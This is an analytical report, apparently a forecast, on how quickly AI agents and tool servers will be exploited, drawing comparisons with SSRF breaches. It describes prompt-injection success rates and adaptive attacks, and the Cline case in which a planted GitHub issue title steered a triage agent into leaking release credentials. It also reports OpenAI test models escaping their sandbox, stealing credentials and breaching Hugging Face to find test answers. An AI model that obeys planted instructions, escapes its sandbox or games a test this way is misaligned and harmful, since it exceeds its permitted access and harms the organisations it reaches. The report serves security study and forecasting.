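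Newer models do much better against the attacks that came out of these competitions. Gray Swan collected about 1,800 of them into a fixed test, which developers now cite in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 puts the chance of a successful attack at 0.1 percent on the first attempt and 1.0 percent within 15 attempts. The previous version, Fable 5, scored 0.6 and 6.5 percent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attackers succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. (The two developers used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so the results are not strictly comparable.)

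A fixed test favours the defender because its attacks aren't adapted to the model being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. They deliberately set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal would achieve, but they are a good reason to distrust a reported success rate near zero.

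Anthropic's card has an even starker example. Gray Swan makes software that refines its own attacks. It trained the software on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer models. Against Claude Opus 5, the software succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93 percent against the same model on the same scenarios. Adding a filter that inspects what tools return before the model acts on it cut the stronger version's rate to 18.21 percent.

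Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers cannot practise on the exact system they will attack. That seems right for a company's private agent, but it is less reassuring for a popular product, which an attacker can buy and practise on.

A forecaster therefore can't apply one injection success rate from these studies to all agents. The studies are useful as evidence that success rates for known attacks have fallen severalfold from one model to the next, while attackers who adapt can still get through.

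### A small chance, repeated

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. At 1 percent per attempt, an attacker has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once after 69 attempts and a 63 percent chance after 100 (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). At 0.1 percent, a 50 percent chance takes 693 attempts, which is still few for someone who can send them by email.

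Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's figures can be used to check how much that matters. The table uses the weaker version of Gray Swan's software, which made 200 attempts at each of the 40 coding scenarios. The third column applies the formula to the average rate.

| Model and protection | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken if attempts were independent | Scenarios actually broken |
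|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5 with the filter | 0.39% | 22 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5 with the filter | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |

In every row, the attacker broke fewer scenarios than the formula predicts because successes were concentrated in the easier ones. Opus 5 resisted all 200 attempts in 13 of the 40 scenarios and failed an average of about eight times in each of the other 27. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern when operating a computer screen without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, the rate would have passed 98 percent by the 20th.

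If half of all agents give way to 2 percent of attempts and the other half never do, the average success rate is still 1 percent. But the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds against a randomly chosen agent is 43 percent, compared with 63 percent if every agent gave way to 1 percent of attempts. All 100 attempts face the same agent design, so a run of failures is evidence that the next attempt will fail too.

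Attackers learn from failures, which should raise their success rate on later attempts. In the competition, though, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants as a group neither improved much nor ran out of ideas. Repeated attempts also give companies more chances to detect an attack. David C expects attackers to need several tries to hone an attack and advises companies to watch for failed tool calls, which may reveal it early. If a company notices the tenth attempt and blocks the sender, the figure for the hundredth no longer applies.

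An attacker who does not care which company falls victim avoids most of these problems by attacking many companies once each. If one message reaches agents at 10,000 companies and the average success rate is 1 percent, the expected number of compromised agents is 100, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But companies running the same model with the same settings will tend to fail or resist together, which makes the actual number vary more. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several families of models, so a message that gets through at one company may well get through at many.

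Thompson's scan of Amazon's customers worked this way too. For a forecast of how many organisations will suffer an agent-mediated compromise, the number of exposed agents therefore matters about as much as the success rate. (Not every success would be a material breach. In Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser, all the successful attacks were in scenarios it rated low in severity.)

### A flaw nobody can repair

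A developer who finds an SSRF flaw can remove it by correcting the code. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The success rates of prompt injection have dropped a long way, in some tests to zero, but the measurements so far are consistent with his view. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. But most attempts by the stronger version of Gray Swan's software succeeded against the newer Opus 5, so a zero in one test doesn't show that the flaw is gone.

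The opposing view is that the owner doesn't need to fix the model if a fooled model can't do much. The SANS Internet Storm Center similarly argues, about intrusions involving AI in general, that the remedy for stolen machine credentials is still narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring. Security teams have long dealt with unreliable components. For example, employees fall for fraudulent emails, so companies require a second signature on large payments.

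David C largely agrees, since his own advice centres on fixed limits outside the model. The disagreement is over whether owners will accept those limits. Anthropic describes any agent that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf as exposed, which covers most of the agents companies want. Removing either ability would make a company much safer but its agent less useful.

Anthropic's answer is a compromise called auto mode, which combines the filter on incoming material with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. None of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 in the browser tests succeeded with auto mode on. This result is impressive, but Anthropic had developed the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and the classifier is also probabilistic. Given the work of Nasr and colleagues, a perfect score against attacks not tuned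 to the defence deserves some caution.

The difference in kind therefore seems manageable if a company restricts its agent, but rather serious otherwise. Most of Amazon's customers took more than five years to adopt a defence that had almost no downside for their software. I see little reason to expect them to be quicker to adopt one that makes a product worse, unless a provider imposes it.

### Code, central control and capable attackers

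A tool that only fetches pages gives an outsider no more control than a typical SSRF flaw does, so IMDSv2 would still protect the credentials of the machine it runs on. But many agents also have a tool that runs code or lets the model set every part of a request, and IMDSv2 does not stop an outsider who steers one of those. In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the intruder was also already running code before harvesting service credentials. IMDSv2, the best-known defence in the SSRF record, would therefore prevent a smaller share of agent compromises than of SSRF breaches, even if every customer enforced it.

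Hosted agents run on the provider's own systems, so the provider can add defences for its customers, an advantage that Amazon's customers lacked. Early in 2026 the security company Check Point found a hidden way for data to leave the environment in which ChatGPT runs code. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, Check Point reported it privately, and OpenAI deployed a fix on February 20, with no evidence that anyone had abused it. Customers did not have to find, test or switch on anything. Anthropic runs its injection filter at all times in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Defences of this kind can reach nearly every user within days, whereas Google's compulsory header did so eventually.

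But the customer still decides which files the agent can read and which tool servers it connects to, and a company that builds its own agent makes most of these choices itself. Central control should make the adoption lag very short for hosted products, while the lag for other agents should stay close to the SSRF figure.

Attackers also have better help than Thompson did. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with suitable tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos has also become better at finding vulnerabilities. Developers try to keep these abilities from criminals. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI says it has strengthened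 its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and Anthropic restricts Mythos to organisations it has vetted. Those safeguards do not cover open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own machines.

Defenders can use the same abilities, and Anthropic sells a product that scans customers' code and suggests patches. For ordinary flaws in tool servers, attackers will probably keep the advantage for a while, because defenders have to install patches as well as find flaws, and the metadata record suggests that customers are slow to install them. For planted text, the main effect is that attackers can easily produce varied attempts. Both effects suggest a shorter exploitation lag than SSRF had.

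Agent software is also replaced quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1. Cloud machines, by contrast, often keep the settings they launched with for as long as they run. But fast replacement spreads a defence only if the new version includes it, and a new model does not replace an old tool server or narrow its permissions.

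A new model may not answer every request. In the coding tests, Anthropic's separate filter for hacking-related requests sent 95 percent of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were on requests that the older model answered. A customer who upgrades may therefore get less of the new model's resistance to attacks than its headline figures imply.

### Other sets of past cases

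David C's precedent is SQL injection, which would lead us to forecast a slower rise and a longer peak. By his dates, SQL injection attacks peaked at least 11 years after programmers learned of the problem. The same interval from 2022, when the term "prompt injection" first appeared, would put the peak in 2033 or later. That is probably too late, since companies are adopting agents faster than they once built websites on databases. SQL injection also became rare once developers adopted a reliable fix, so using it as the reference class would imply a similar decline for prompt injection. David C rejects that part of the comparison.

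Databases left open to the internet without a password are a better match for unprotected tool servers. An attacker can find either one by scanning, and doesn't need to craft a special request or fool a model. In early 2017, criminals wiped thousands of open MongoDB databases within weeks and demanded ransoms for the data. On this comparison, attacks would follow exposure almost immediately, and the number of victims would depend mainly on how many owners accepted an unsafe default. Forecasters who use this comparison for tool servers should keep that estimate separate from the one for planted text, where it would overstate how quickly attackers act.

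Fraudulent email may be the closest match for planted text. Each attempt has some chance of success, nobody has a complete fix, and an attacker can send the same message to thousands of targets. Companies have reduced the losses with filters, training and limits on what one deceived person can do, but the attacks have never gone away. Using fraudulent email as the reference class would barely change the estimate of when attacks begin, but it would greatly change the long-run estimate, because the forecast would no longer assume that breaches fade once a defence reaches most of the installed base.

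## Establishing what has already happened to agents

There is only one publicly recorded case of an outsider steering an organisation's own agent and causing damage that the organisation confirmed. In that case, in February 2026, someone took over the release channel of Cline, an AI coding tool. Agents have thus had their first breach with material harm, but they have not reached the milestone of repeated exploitation, which requires ten affected organisations within twelve months. The milestone dates differ between attacks that plant text for a model to read and attacks that exploit flaws in tool servers.

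| Milestone | Planted text | Flaws in tool servers |
|---|---|---|
| Public description | 2023 | By May 2025 |
| First documented malicious use | By early February 2026 | April 2026 |
| First breach with material harm | February 17, 2026 | None confirmed |
| Ten such breaches within twelve months | Not reached | Not reached |

The first date is that of the paper by Greshake and others. The May 2025 date comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute about an SSRF flaw in a small tool server that turns web pages into plain text. An attacker could plant text that made an agent use the tool on addresses the attacker chose. Anthropic had released MCP only six months earlier.

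Since then researchers have reported thousands of weaknesses in tool servers, and attackers are known to have used very few of them.

### What "possible" means in a scan

The most widely quoted figure comes from the security company BlueRock. According to the blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), the company scanned over 7,000 tool servers open to the internet in early 2026 and found possible SSRF in 36.7 percent of them, or about 2,600. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* reports that these servers all fetched addresses without restricting where they led.

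That makes a server suspect, but not necessarily vulnerable, because a web-reading tool is meant to fetch any address. The tool gives an outsider a way in only if the server can reach something private and the outsider can call the tool or steer the agent that calls it. A scan can rarely show whether either condition holds. Accounts of the figure also differ on its base. Most apply it to every server scanned, but some apply it only to servers that accept outside addresses, which would mean fewer suspect servers.

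Two other studies found much less SSRF. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, sent test requests to running servers in July. *Stars Don't Save You*, by the research team at the security company TrendAI, matched results from an automated source code audit with listings in four directories of tool servers.

| Study | Servers examined | Method | SSRF reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueRock | Over 7,000 | Scan of exposed servers | 36.7% possibly vulnerable |
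| Padilla | 414 | Live tests | 7.0% (29 servers) |
| TrendAI | 9,695 | Automated audit of code | At most 4.4% (422 issues) |

An earlier TrendAI study gives an idea of how many false alarms an automated audit can raise. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, had an AI agent look for flaws in the code of more than 19,000 tool servers, and it flagged 17,558. A second pass, with instructions to drop anything imaginary or unproven, left just over 15,000. Oliveira and Fiser drew 2,287 of these at random, had a different model check them, and reviewed by hand the 438 that it kept. They confirmed 93, so only about 4 percent of the flaws that survived the second pass were real. (The checking model may have thrown out some real ones, which would make the true share higher.)

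Oliveira and Fiser's estimate for the whole set contains an error. They multiply 19,000 repositories by 4 percent and get about 770 vulnerable ones, but the 4 percent is a share of flagged flaws. Applied to the 15,000 flagged flaws, it gives about 610 real flaws, in fewer than 610 repositories because some have more than one. TrendAI's later study reports security issues in 2,259 of 9,695 servers, or 23 percent, well above Oliveira and Fiser's upper estimate of 8.6 percent for exploitable servers. Many of the issues TrendAI counted probably could not be exploited, so even the 4.4 percent for SSRF may be too high.

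Padilla's 7 percent seems like the best figure for servers that an outsider can reach, because it comes from running servers, but some of the evidence behind it is thin. In the one SSRF case that the paper describes in detail, Padilla concluded that a server could reach the metadata service, and by implication cloud credentials, because the server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a metadata service normally answers at once, so the delay could equally mean that nothing answered.

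Padilla also cites an estimate of more than 21,000 tool servers reachable from the internet in May 2026. Seven percent of those would be about 1,500, or between 1,000 and 2,000 after allowing for sampling error alone. Many probably have no company network behind them. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 were gone three days later, as would be expected of short-lived experiments. But only nine of the 41 servers with the most severe flaws were gone, so those servers seem to last longer.

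Padilla found that 91.8 percent of the audited servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting access. Padilla's discussion at one point calls these servers unauthenticated, but some of them used other kinds of key. In the one round where Padilla counted servers whose tools worked with no credential, 106 of 464 did, or 23 percent.

Counts of exposed servers vary even more than the flaw rates. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* found 1,467, nearly three times its previous total. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports OX Security's estimate of up to 200,000. Both are estimates of how many servers someone could attack, not evidence of actual attacks.

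### How makers responded

Five published SSRF flaws in tool servers show a wide range of responses.

| Tool server | Flaw made public | Response |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-markdownify-server, which converts web pages | May 29, 2025 | No fix listed almost a year later |
| Microsoft's MarkItDown, which converts documents | January 2026 | Microsoft saw no significant risk |
| A popular connector for Atlassian's products | February 2026 | Version 0.17.0 restricts where the server can send requests |
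| Microsoft's Azure tool server | March 10, 2026 | Fixed, along with wider changes |
| Grafana's tool server | 2026 | Fixed the month before the finder published |

Microsoft handled its two cases very differently. For the Azure server, which lets agents manage cloud resources, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26118* (2026) records that Microsoft reserved a catalogue number on February 11, so it knew of the flaw at least 27 days before the public notice. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26118* (2026) links to the repaired releases. PolicyLayer's *Azure MCP Server* reports that Microsoft also deleted a risky tool and replaced an old way of connecting to the server with one that requires authentication. Customers who upgrade get that protection automatically, whereas Amazon's customers had to opt in to IMDSv2 when it came out.

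PolicyLayer calls the attack unauthenticated, but Microsoft, which had to investigate the flaw, describes an attacker who already has some authorisation, and far fewer people could be that attacker.

MarkItDown had a similar weakness, and BlueRock showed that it could expose cloud credentials when the server ran on an Amazon machine with the old metadata service. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the scenario required a user to deliberately use the feature in a way it wasn't designed for. That is a fair point about a person who types an address into a program on their own laptop, but it is much weaker when an agent calls the tool, because the model then picks the address and may pick one from a document that a stranger wrote. *Otto Support*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, advises running the server only where other machines can't reach it, since it does not support authentication.

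The danger is real for Amazon machines that still accept the old metadata service. Petri says the danger remains significant because most Amazon machines still rely on that service, but Datadog's surveys don't support that claim about most machines.

The Atlassian connector had over 4 million downloads when researchers disclosed its flaws. By default, it accepted connections from anyone on the same network without authentication. The researchers combined the SSRF with another flaw to take control of a developer's machine. Bishop Fox does not date the first private report, so it is unclear how long the fix took.

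According to SC Media, the security company Pillar Security found that a caller could make the tool server of Grafana, which makes monitoring software, send requests to internal addresses and read the replies. The caller controlled much more of each request than its address, so in some test setups Pillar got credentials even from IMDSv2, Amazon's token-gated service. This is the first concrete case in the agent record of the IMDSv2 limit described earlier. A second weakness let strangers call the tools with session identifiers that the server had never issued. Grafana added optional protection, which it considered an improvement rather than a vulnerability fix. Customers who leave the option off are in much the same position as Amazon's customers in 2019.

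Small projects were slower or did nothing. As of May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2025-5276* still listed no solution for the flaw in the web-page converter, 353 days after INCIBE's notice. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes two responses to flaws of a different type. The maintainer of a tool server for managing clusters of machines replied after 80 days that it had fixed the problem. The team behind Archon, another project, dismissed the report because its software was "meant to just be a local app right now".

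### Half a day, or three and a half

Attackers have also targeted the software that runs AI models. LMDeploy, a toolkit for running models on an organisation's own machines, fetched images from user-supplied addresses without checking them, which is a basic SSRF flaw. GitHub published a notice about the flaw in its main database on April 21, 2026. The security company Sysdig set up a decoy running the vulnerable version, and its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports an attack on the decoy 12 hours and 31 minutes after the notice.

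The attacker asked for cloud credentials and then checked which other services the machine could reach, making ten requests in eight minutes. Nobody had published demonstration code, so the attacker presumably worked from the notice, which named the faulty function.

Sysdig's 12-hour figure excludes a notice that LMDeploy's maintainers posted in their own repository on April 18, because such notices are hard to search for. Under the rule adopted earlier, the lag is measured from the first public notice, which makes it about three and a half days. That is still fast, but it is seven times as long as the 12 hours reported in the news. The first attack may have come sooner, though, because Sysdig deployed its decoy only after the notice and could not have seen an earlier attack on somebody else.

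The attack on LMDeploy was an ordinary SSRF attempt on a new kind of product. LMDeploy is neither an agent nor a tool server, and the attacker did not have to trick a model. The established defence would have worked. Sysdig recommends enforcing IMDSv2 on such machines before any other control for this class of flaw.

### The Cline release

Cline's maintainers used an AI agent to sort the reports that anyone can post on the project's GitHub page. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that text in the title of a report could steer the agent. An outsider could then exploit weaknesses in Cline's release process to obtain the credentials for publishing new versions. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recounts that Khan published his findings on February 9, 2026. Eight days later, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline that also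 installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computer of anyone who updated.

The version stayed up for about eight hours. It affected only Cline's command-line edition, not its code editor extensions, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cline then withdrew the version, revoked the stolen publishing token and changed its release process to support another authentication method.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The headline equates downloads with machines, but automated builds also download packages, and one developer may do so several times. Microsoft's security team saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The attacker also chose a fairly mild payload, since OpenClaw is a real product, and could have published something much worse with the same token.

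The eight days between Khan's post and the release probably aren't an exploitation lag. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that Cline's maintainers ignored Khan's last private email on February 7, but repaired the flaw about 30 minutes after he went public and deleted the vulnerable automation the same day. Nobody could have steered the agent that way after February 9, so the thief almost certainly had the token by then and waited to use it. The newsletter also attributes a series of test reports to the attacker's account, the last of them from January 31. If that is right, the first malicious use came at least nine days before the public notice, and the lag is negative, as it was for Exchange.

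Khan denies that the test reports were his. In a statement that the AI Incident Database has collected, he says that he tried the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository and that someone else was responsible for the real attack.

The repair was fast but still came too late, because closing the hole did nothing about a token that had already leaked through it. The agent also had more access than it needed, as Capital One's firewall did. It could run commands, which sorting reports hardly requires.

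Cline counts as an agent-mediated compromise with material harm. An outsider steered the company's agent, reached its credentials and took control of its release channel, and Cline confirmed the unauthorised release. The developers who installed the bad version are not further cases, because nobody steered their agents to get in. They were customers of a compromised supplier, like the retailer in the earlier example whose chatbot company lost its tokens.

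### Attacks on tool servers

The best candidate for a real attack on a tool server involves nginx-ui, a program for managing web servers through a browser. Its developers had recently added a tool server so that agents could manage the machines too, and one of its connection points did not check who was calling. Machine Herald's *MCPwn Flaw in Nginx UI Becomes the First Major MCP Vulnerability Exploited* (2026) reported in April that attackers were using the flaw to take over servers, and that about 2,600 were exposed. An AI model wrote that article from four other sources, so it is weaker evidence than an investigator's report.

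This is the real version of the manufacturer's open tool server, and it meets the test for malicious use. It does not yet meet the test for a breach with material harm, because no named organisation has confirmed a loss. Attackers could reach the 2,600 servers, but how many they took over is unknown.

A second case is harder to classify. In September 2025 someone published a tool server that posed as the official one for the email service Postmark and secretly copied every message to an outside address. AuthZed, which sells access-control software, includes the incident in a timeline of breaches. The attacker wrote the program and did not have to steer someone else's, so the case resembles a counterfeit app more than a forged request. A forecaster who includes it would date the first malicious use of a tool server seven months earlier.

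Other reports describe more activity but add no case that anyone can check. CYFIRMA's *EXPLOITATION OF MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL IN AGENTIC AI DEPLOYMENTS* refers to confirmed intrusions in which the attackers went undetected for 14 days or more, but the confirmation is the company's own. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for planting text aimed at agents, which suggests that they expect to profit from it.

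### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the intrusion that drew the most attention in 2026, AI agents acted on their own. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype not intended for release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran them in an environment without open internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

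*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to July 9–13. OpenAI dates the first internet access to July 8 and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

The agents obtained cloud and other credentials, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained the equivalent of administrator control over one cluster, downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that anyone tampered with the public models and datasets on the site.

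Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and went to the police. When its investigators tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, safeguards blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack had ended, and told Hugging Face the next day. According to a timeline that the software developer Willison pieced together from an OpenAI talk, OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some leaked credentials and heard that they had already been revoked because the attacker had used them.

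JFrog, which makes Artifactory, fixed the flaws. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) links to release notes that credit OpenAI with eight of them.

SSRF was part of the background to this. In May, agents in an OpenAI training run used an SSRF flaw in the same package service to reach the internet. They used a forged request to get out of a private network, whereas Thompson had used one to get into a private network from the internet.

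The intrusion shows forecasters what a persistent agent can do once it has a foothold, though it does not count as an agent-mediated compromise. The agent was after test answers, but a criminal with a comparable model would have had a different goal.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counted five cases by September in disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In each, agents left a test environment and reached real organisations. The Indian Express reported the same month that Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three companies.

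AI-assisted hacking produced more victims. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies by giving loose instructions to two commercial coding agents. Dekel and Fakterman track other such campaigns. A forecaster who counted the novice's victims as agent-mediated would conclude that agents had already passed the milestone of ten organisations in a year.

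### How counts go wrong

Many entries in lists of agent attacks are demonstrations. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, covers "four July attacks", all by research teams. AuthZed's timeline of breaches includes a weakness that the security company GitGuardian found while researching the platform of Smithery, a firm that hosts tool servers. PolicyLayer lists the Azure flaw as an incident, but it describes a researcher's demonstration at a conference. Under the rules adopted earlier, all of these count only as public descriptions.

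The case of Cathedral, a security startup, is harder to classify. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that in October Cathedral's AI agents found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, and that Anthropic confirmed they had gained limited access. Abdullahi (2026) covers the same event in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Someone cataloguing incidents could classify it differently depending on whether they followed "reached" or "breached". Cathedral's own agents got in through third-party software, so nobody steered one of Anthropic's agents.

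Reports of attack traffic can also overstate what has happened to agents. The Hacker News (2026) reported that LMDeploy's flaw was being actively exploited. That is defensible under the test borrowed from CISA, but the evidence was one visitor to Sysdig's own decoy, and no victim lost anything. A diary from the SANS Internet Storm Center describes repeated probes for AI services on a machine that did not run any. The senders were trying every address they could and included some requests for cloud credentials.

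Duplicate reports can also distort the count. The AI Incident Database has one record for Cline, containing reports whose titles call the event a supply chain attack, a cache poisoning, "Clinejection" and an unauthorised publication. Someone who counted titles would get four incidents, and someone who searched for "prompt injection" would miss most of them. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) retold the novice's campaign in August, six weeks after Fadilpašić, and a reader who took the two articles for separate campaigns could count 28 companies instead of 14.

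Victims are hard to count even in a well-documented incident such as the July intrusion, which had one victim or several depending on the definition. Modal Labs, a company that rents out computing power, said that OpenAI's agents had also accessed its systems. Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's infrastructure was intact and that one of Modal's customers had left a service open. OpenAI says that its models got into four accounts at four services.

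Cross's headline puts the number of organisations at ten, but the article counts five cases. The number ten appears in the article only as a result from a separate study by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The headline figure seems to come from mistaking those test runs for organisations.

### One confirmed event

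That leaves Cline as the only confirmed agent-mediated compromise in the two years between the release of MCP and early December 2026. The total is one with or without attacks that go directly to a tool server, because nobody has confirmed a loss through nginx-ui. Counting malicious use without a confirmed victim adds nginx-ui and brings the total to two. Adding the counterfeit Postmark server brings it to three. The theft of about $106,000 from a trading agent does not count because the thief took money that the agent handled, and the definition requires access to an organisation's internal systems or credentials.

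The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher, as it was for SSRF. Planted text is harder to spot in a log than a request for credentials, so a company whose agent leaked a few documents may never find out.

But we have less reason to assume an undercount as large as the one Thompson's trial revealed. Hardly anyone was looking for stolen metadata credentials in early 2019, whereas in 2026 dozens of security companies were looking for attacks on agents and had related products to sell. The industry got four laboratory demonstrations into the headlines, so it would have publicized ten real breaches if it had known of them. Large-scale theft through agents would probably have surfaced by now, but small thefts might well not have. The estimates should therefore start from one event, or three on the widest defensible reading, and treat both counts as minimums.

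## Estimating how quickly agents will be exploited

One confirmed event is a weak basis for a forecast, but it allows a comparison with how long attackers took to exploit SSRF and a rough estimate of how often more such events will happen.

### Three years against four and a half

Riancho described the route from a web flaw to cloud credentials in August 2014, and the first documented thefts came 55 months later. Greshake and others described indirect prompt injection, the planted-text attack, in February 2023, and Cline's unauthorised release followed 36 months later. Attackers therefore seem to have needed about two thirds as long for agents (36/55, or about 0.65), but other reasonable ways of measuring the lags give very different ratios.

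| What is compared | SSRF (months) | Agents (months) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public description to first confirmed breach | 55 | 36 | 0.65 |
| The same, with SSRF counted from Amazon's roles in 2012 | About 84 | 36 | 0.43 |
| The same, with agents counted from the release of MCP | 55 | 15 | 0.27 |
| Public description to a breach affecting 100 million people | 55 | At least 46 | At least 0.84 |

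There is a good argument for the 15 months in the third row, since few organisations had agents with access to internal systems in early 2023. But only the last row compares breaches of similar size. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline found no evidence that user data had been exposed, whereas Capital One lost data on about 106 million people. No breach involving agents has reached that scale, so their lag is still growing.

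Even if everyone agreed on the dates, one pair of cases would be weak evidence of how quickly attackers usually act. Suppose these waiting times follow an exponential distribution, as the gaps between random events do. If two waits have the same average, the chance that the first is at most r times the second is r/(1 + r). For r = 0.65 that is 39 percent, so agents would often appear to be exploited this much sooner by chance alone.

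The same formula reaches 95 percent at r = 19, so the 90 percent interval for the true ratio runs from 0.65/19 to 0.65 × 19, or about 0.03 to 12. These two dates would not be surprising even if attackers were thirty times faster with agents, or twelve times slower. The lag comparison is a reason to doubt claims that agents are being exploited at unprecedented speed, but it is too imprecise to use for scaling a forecast.

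### From a count to a probability

If k events happened in the last T months, the chance of at least one more in the next h months is roughly

1 − (T / (T + h))<sup>k + 0.5</sup>

The fraction T/(T + h) is the share of the whole period, past and future, that has already passed. Suppose three events fell at random within 18 months. Each had a 12 in 18 chance of falling in the first 12 months, so the chance that all three did is (12/18)<sup>3</sup>, where the exponent is the number of events. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one event fell in the last six months.

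The estimated rate is (k + 0.5)/T, where k is the number of events and T is the length of the record. Adding half an event keeps the estimate above zero when k is zero, because a short record with no events isn't proof that they never happen. The half comes from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption in Bayesian statistics for an unknown rate.

With three events in 12 months, the chance of another within six months is 1 − (12/18)<sup>3.5</sup>, or 76 percent. With no breach on Capital One's scale in 24 months, the chance of one in the next 24 is 1 − (24/48)<sup>0.5</sup>, or 29 percent. In the second example, the exponent comes entirely from the half event added to the count. Adding a whole event instead, which is also defensible, would give 50 percent.

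The real record covers about 24 months, from the release of MCP to early December 2026.

| Count used | Next 6 months | Next 12 months | Next 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: Cline, the only confirmed compromise | 28% | 46% | 65% |
| Three: adding nginx-ui and the counterfeit Postmark server | 54% | 76% | 91% |
| None: a breach on Capital One's scale | 11% | 18% | 29% |

The three rows give forecasts of different things. The 76 percent comes from a count that includes attacks without a confirmed victim, so it estimates the chance of another attack of that broader kind, not of another confirmed breach.

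The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting from the Greshake paper gives a 46-month record and lowers the 12-month chance of another confirmed compromise from 46 to 29 percent. Counting only the last 12 months raises it to 65 percent, but shortening the window after seeing when the event happened biases the estimate. MCP's release is a fair starting point because it roughly marks when organisations began connecting agents to their own systems in large numbers.

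The formula also assumes that events arrive at a steady rate, which is probably wrong for agents. If the rate in the forecast period is m times the past rate, each future month counts as m past months, so h in the formula becomes m × h.

### Faster attacks on single flaws

Attackers now exploit individual flaws much sooner than they did when Thompson scanned Amazon's customers. Google, which owns Mandiant, tracks the time between the release of a fix and the first attack, and *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects the figures.

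| Period | Days from fix to first attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

xm4ch1ne describes these as medians, but Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the summary of Mandiant's own annual report, calls the 2025 figure a mean. A few flaws that attackers used for months before anyone noticed could pull a mean below zero while the typical flaw still had a positive lag.

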